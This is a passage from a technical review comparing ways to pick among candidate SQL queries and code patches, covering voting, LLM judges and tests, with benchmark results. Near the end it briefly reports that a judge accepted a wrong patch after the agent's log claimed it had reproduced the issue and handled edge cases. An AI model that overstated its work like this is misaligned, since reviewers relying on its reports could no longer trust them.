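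Other questions depend on the benchmark's conventions. For "Which gas station has the highest amount of revenue?", the reference query adds up the amounts alone, while two queries multiply price by amount, which sounds reasonable. A judge trained on BIRD could learn such conventions, which may explain part of its lead over voting. Kikot and colleagues corrected about 50 reference answers in the development set that they considered obviously wrong. This is about 3% of the questions, roughly the size of the gains in the table.

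Han and colleagues trained a scoring model only on BIRD. It raised accuracy on BIRD by 0.8 points but slightly lowered accuracy on databases of medical records and scientific data.

Jeong and colleagues gave the judge this knowledge without training it. For every training question, a model wrote notes on how the wording maps to tables, operations and the expected output. The judge then ranked several candidates at once, with notes from similar questions in its prompt. With 32 candidates, this method scored 72.75% and 72.10% on the two sets in the table, 1.8 and 2.2 points above voting, with about five calls per question. Using several orderings and a trained scoring model to break ties raised the scores to 73.08% and 72.62%.

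A system can also use the size of the majority to decide when to call a judge. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.954 between the size of the majority and accuracy on BIRD. Judging only the uncertain cases beat plain voting by 0.7 to 1.0 points for three models. Voting alone remains a strong baseline. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) reports that a Databricks model using a vote over seven samples led BIRD's single-model category in September 2025.

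### A small database for the judge

A judge that compares result tables often cannot check them because the database is too large to fit in a prompt. For a BIRD question about which active school district has the highest average reading score, one query returns "Santa Cruz County Office of Education" and another returns "Palo Alto Unified", and the names don't show which is right.

Kikot and colleagues deal with this by extracting a few rows on which the two queries still return different results, which serve as a separating input. They run the queries on a database system that records which rows contributed to each result, then sample from those rows. A model reads the small tables and answers the original question, and they choose the query whose result matches the model's answer.

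The search found suitable rows for 95% of pairs, and the method beat the three selectors Kikot and colleagues compared it with when there were only two or three candidates and no vote to rely on. Its weak point was that the model sometimes misread the small tables. On one question about credit card holders, the model answered wrongly 23% or 35% of the time, depending on how the prompt formatted the rows. Kikot and colleagues therefore ask the model three times and take the majority answer.

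### Committees of judges

Ullah and Serwadda tested judges that accept or reject each query instead of choosing the best of several. They had 15 open models write SQL for 82 questions about an online shop and used the six most accurate models as judges. Each judge assessed all 492 queries those six wrote. A committee of judges accepted a query only if every member rated it correct.

Each committee's score was the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong ones it accepted. A committee that accepts everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The best single judges scored just under 0.4, and some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones.

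The best committees of two or three did slightly better. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. Under this rule, an extra member can only add rejections, so a larger committee suits users who would rather check a good query by hand than accept a bad one. Committees with the two strongest models usually ranked near the top.

The rates for wrong queries are rough estimates because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly, leaving few wrong queries to judge.

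### Why patches are hard to compare

In repository patching, the task is usually a bug report, and each candidate is a patch that edits one or more files. To compare two patches by behaviour, the selector has to install the project with each patch and run tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each task may need its own sandbox, and that test results may not distinguish the patches.

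The project's existing tests help only a little in choosing among patches. They were already in place when someone found the bug, so even a patch that changes nothing usually passes them. They mainly catch patches that break something else.

Many systems therefore vote on the text. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the repair system Agentless removes formatting differences and submits a patch from the largest group of identical ones. Other systems on the SWE-bench leaderboards compare syntax trees or embeddings, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). All of these methods can split votes between two patches that fix the same bug in different ways.

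Voting on patch text can penalise better patches. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) found that patches with a new test often lost the vote. Tests vary more than fixes do, so these patches split into small groups. Grouping patches by their non-test files removes this bias.

### Tests and judges on the same patches

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with a judge on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues. It sampled 26 patches per issue from a 32-billion-parameter model.

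For the test-based selector, they trained another model to explore the project and write tests for the bug. The selector kept the patches that did best on the existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that read each patch and the full log of the agent's work, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

The hybrid keeps only the patches that the judge rates highest, removes those that do worse on the existing tests, and ranks the rest by how many new tests they pass. The judge's probability breaks ties.

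| Selector | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Judge | 42.8 |
| Existing and new tests | 43.7 |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4 |
| Judge, existing and new tests | 51.0 |
| Perfect selector | 64.4 |

The hybrid beat tests alone by 7.3 points, or about 36 issues. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Many passed even with the bug present, and others had errors that made them fail on the correct fix. A few accepted wrong patches and rejected right ones, which is a reason to let the judge filter the patches first, a step that added 1.2 points.

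Without the agent's log of its work, the judge's score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. But the log could also mislead the judge, which accepted one wrong patch after the agent had written that it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases. The experiment did not include voting on the patches' text.

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), a later comparison, does include agreement between patches. It pools patches from several systems, which together solved 443 of the 500 issues, while the best single system solved 396. Its PatchFusion method builds a patch from edits that recur across the candidates, without running any tests. PatchFusion beat consensus and judge-based selectors, and repaired 38 more SWE-bench bugs than picking a patch at random.

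Judges have added less when the models writing the patches were stronger. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that selecting from 32 patches per issue gained 4.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and up to 7.9 for smaller ones. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices solved 78.2% of the issues, compared with 76.8% for the best single model and 84.4% for a perfect selector.

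*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used this method with the same model to write and judge the patches. Selection raised the score by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

### When running the output helps

Voting on results is a reasonable default for queries because a query's result is the answer the user asked for. Passing the existing tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct, since the tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A query that returns the right table by luck does no harm if the user needs the answer once. If the query feeds a monthly report, it may fail when the data change, and running it on several databases beforehand could reveal the mistake.

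The remaining errors also need different fixes. In the chlorine example, the right query returned a different result from the wrong ones, but only a better reading of the question could show which was right. With patches, running the tests often fails to distinguish the candidates, so better tests help directly. When Jain and colleagues replaced their trained test writer's tests with those from Agentless, whose model writes tests without exploring the project, the hybrid's score fell from 51.0% to 48.8%.
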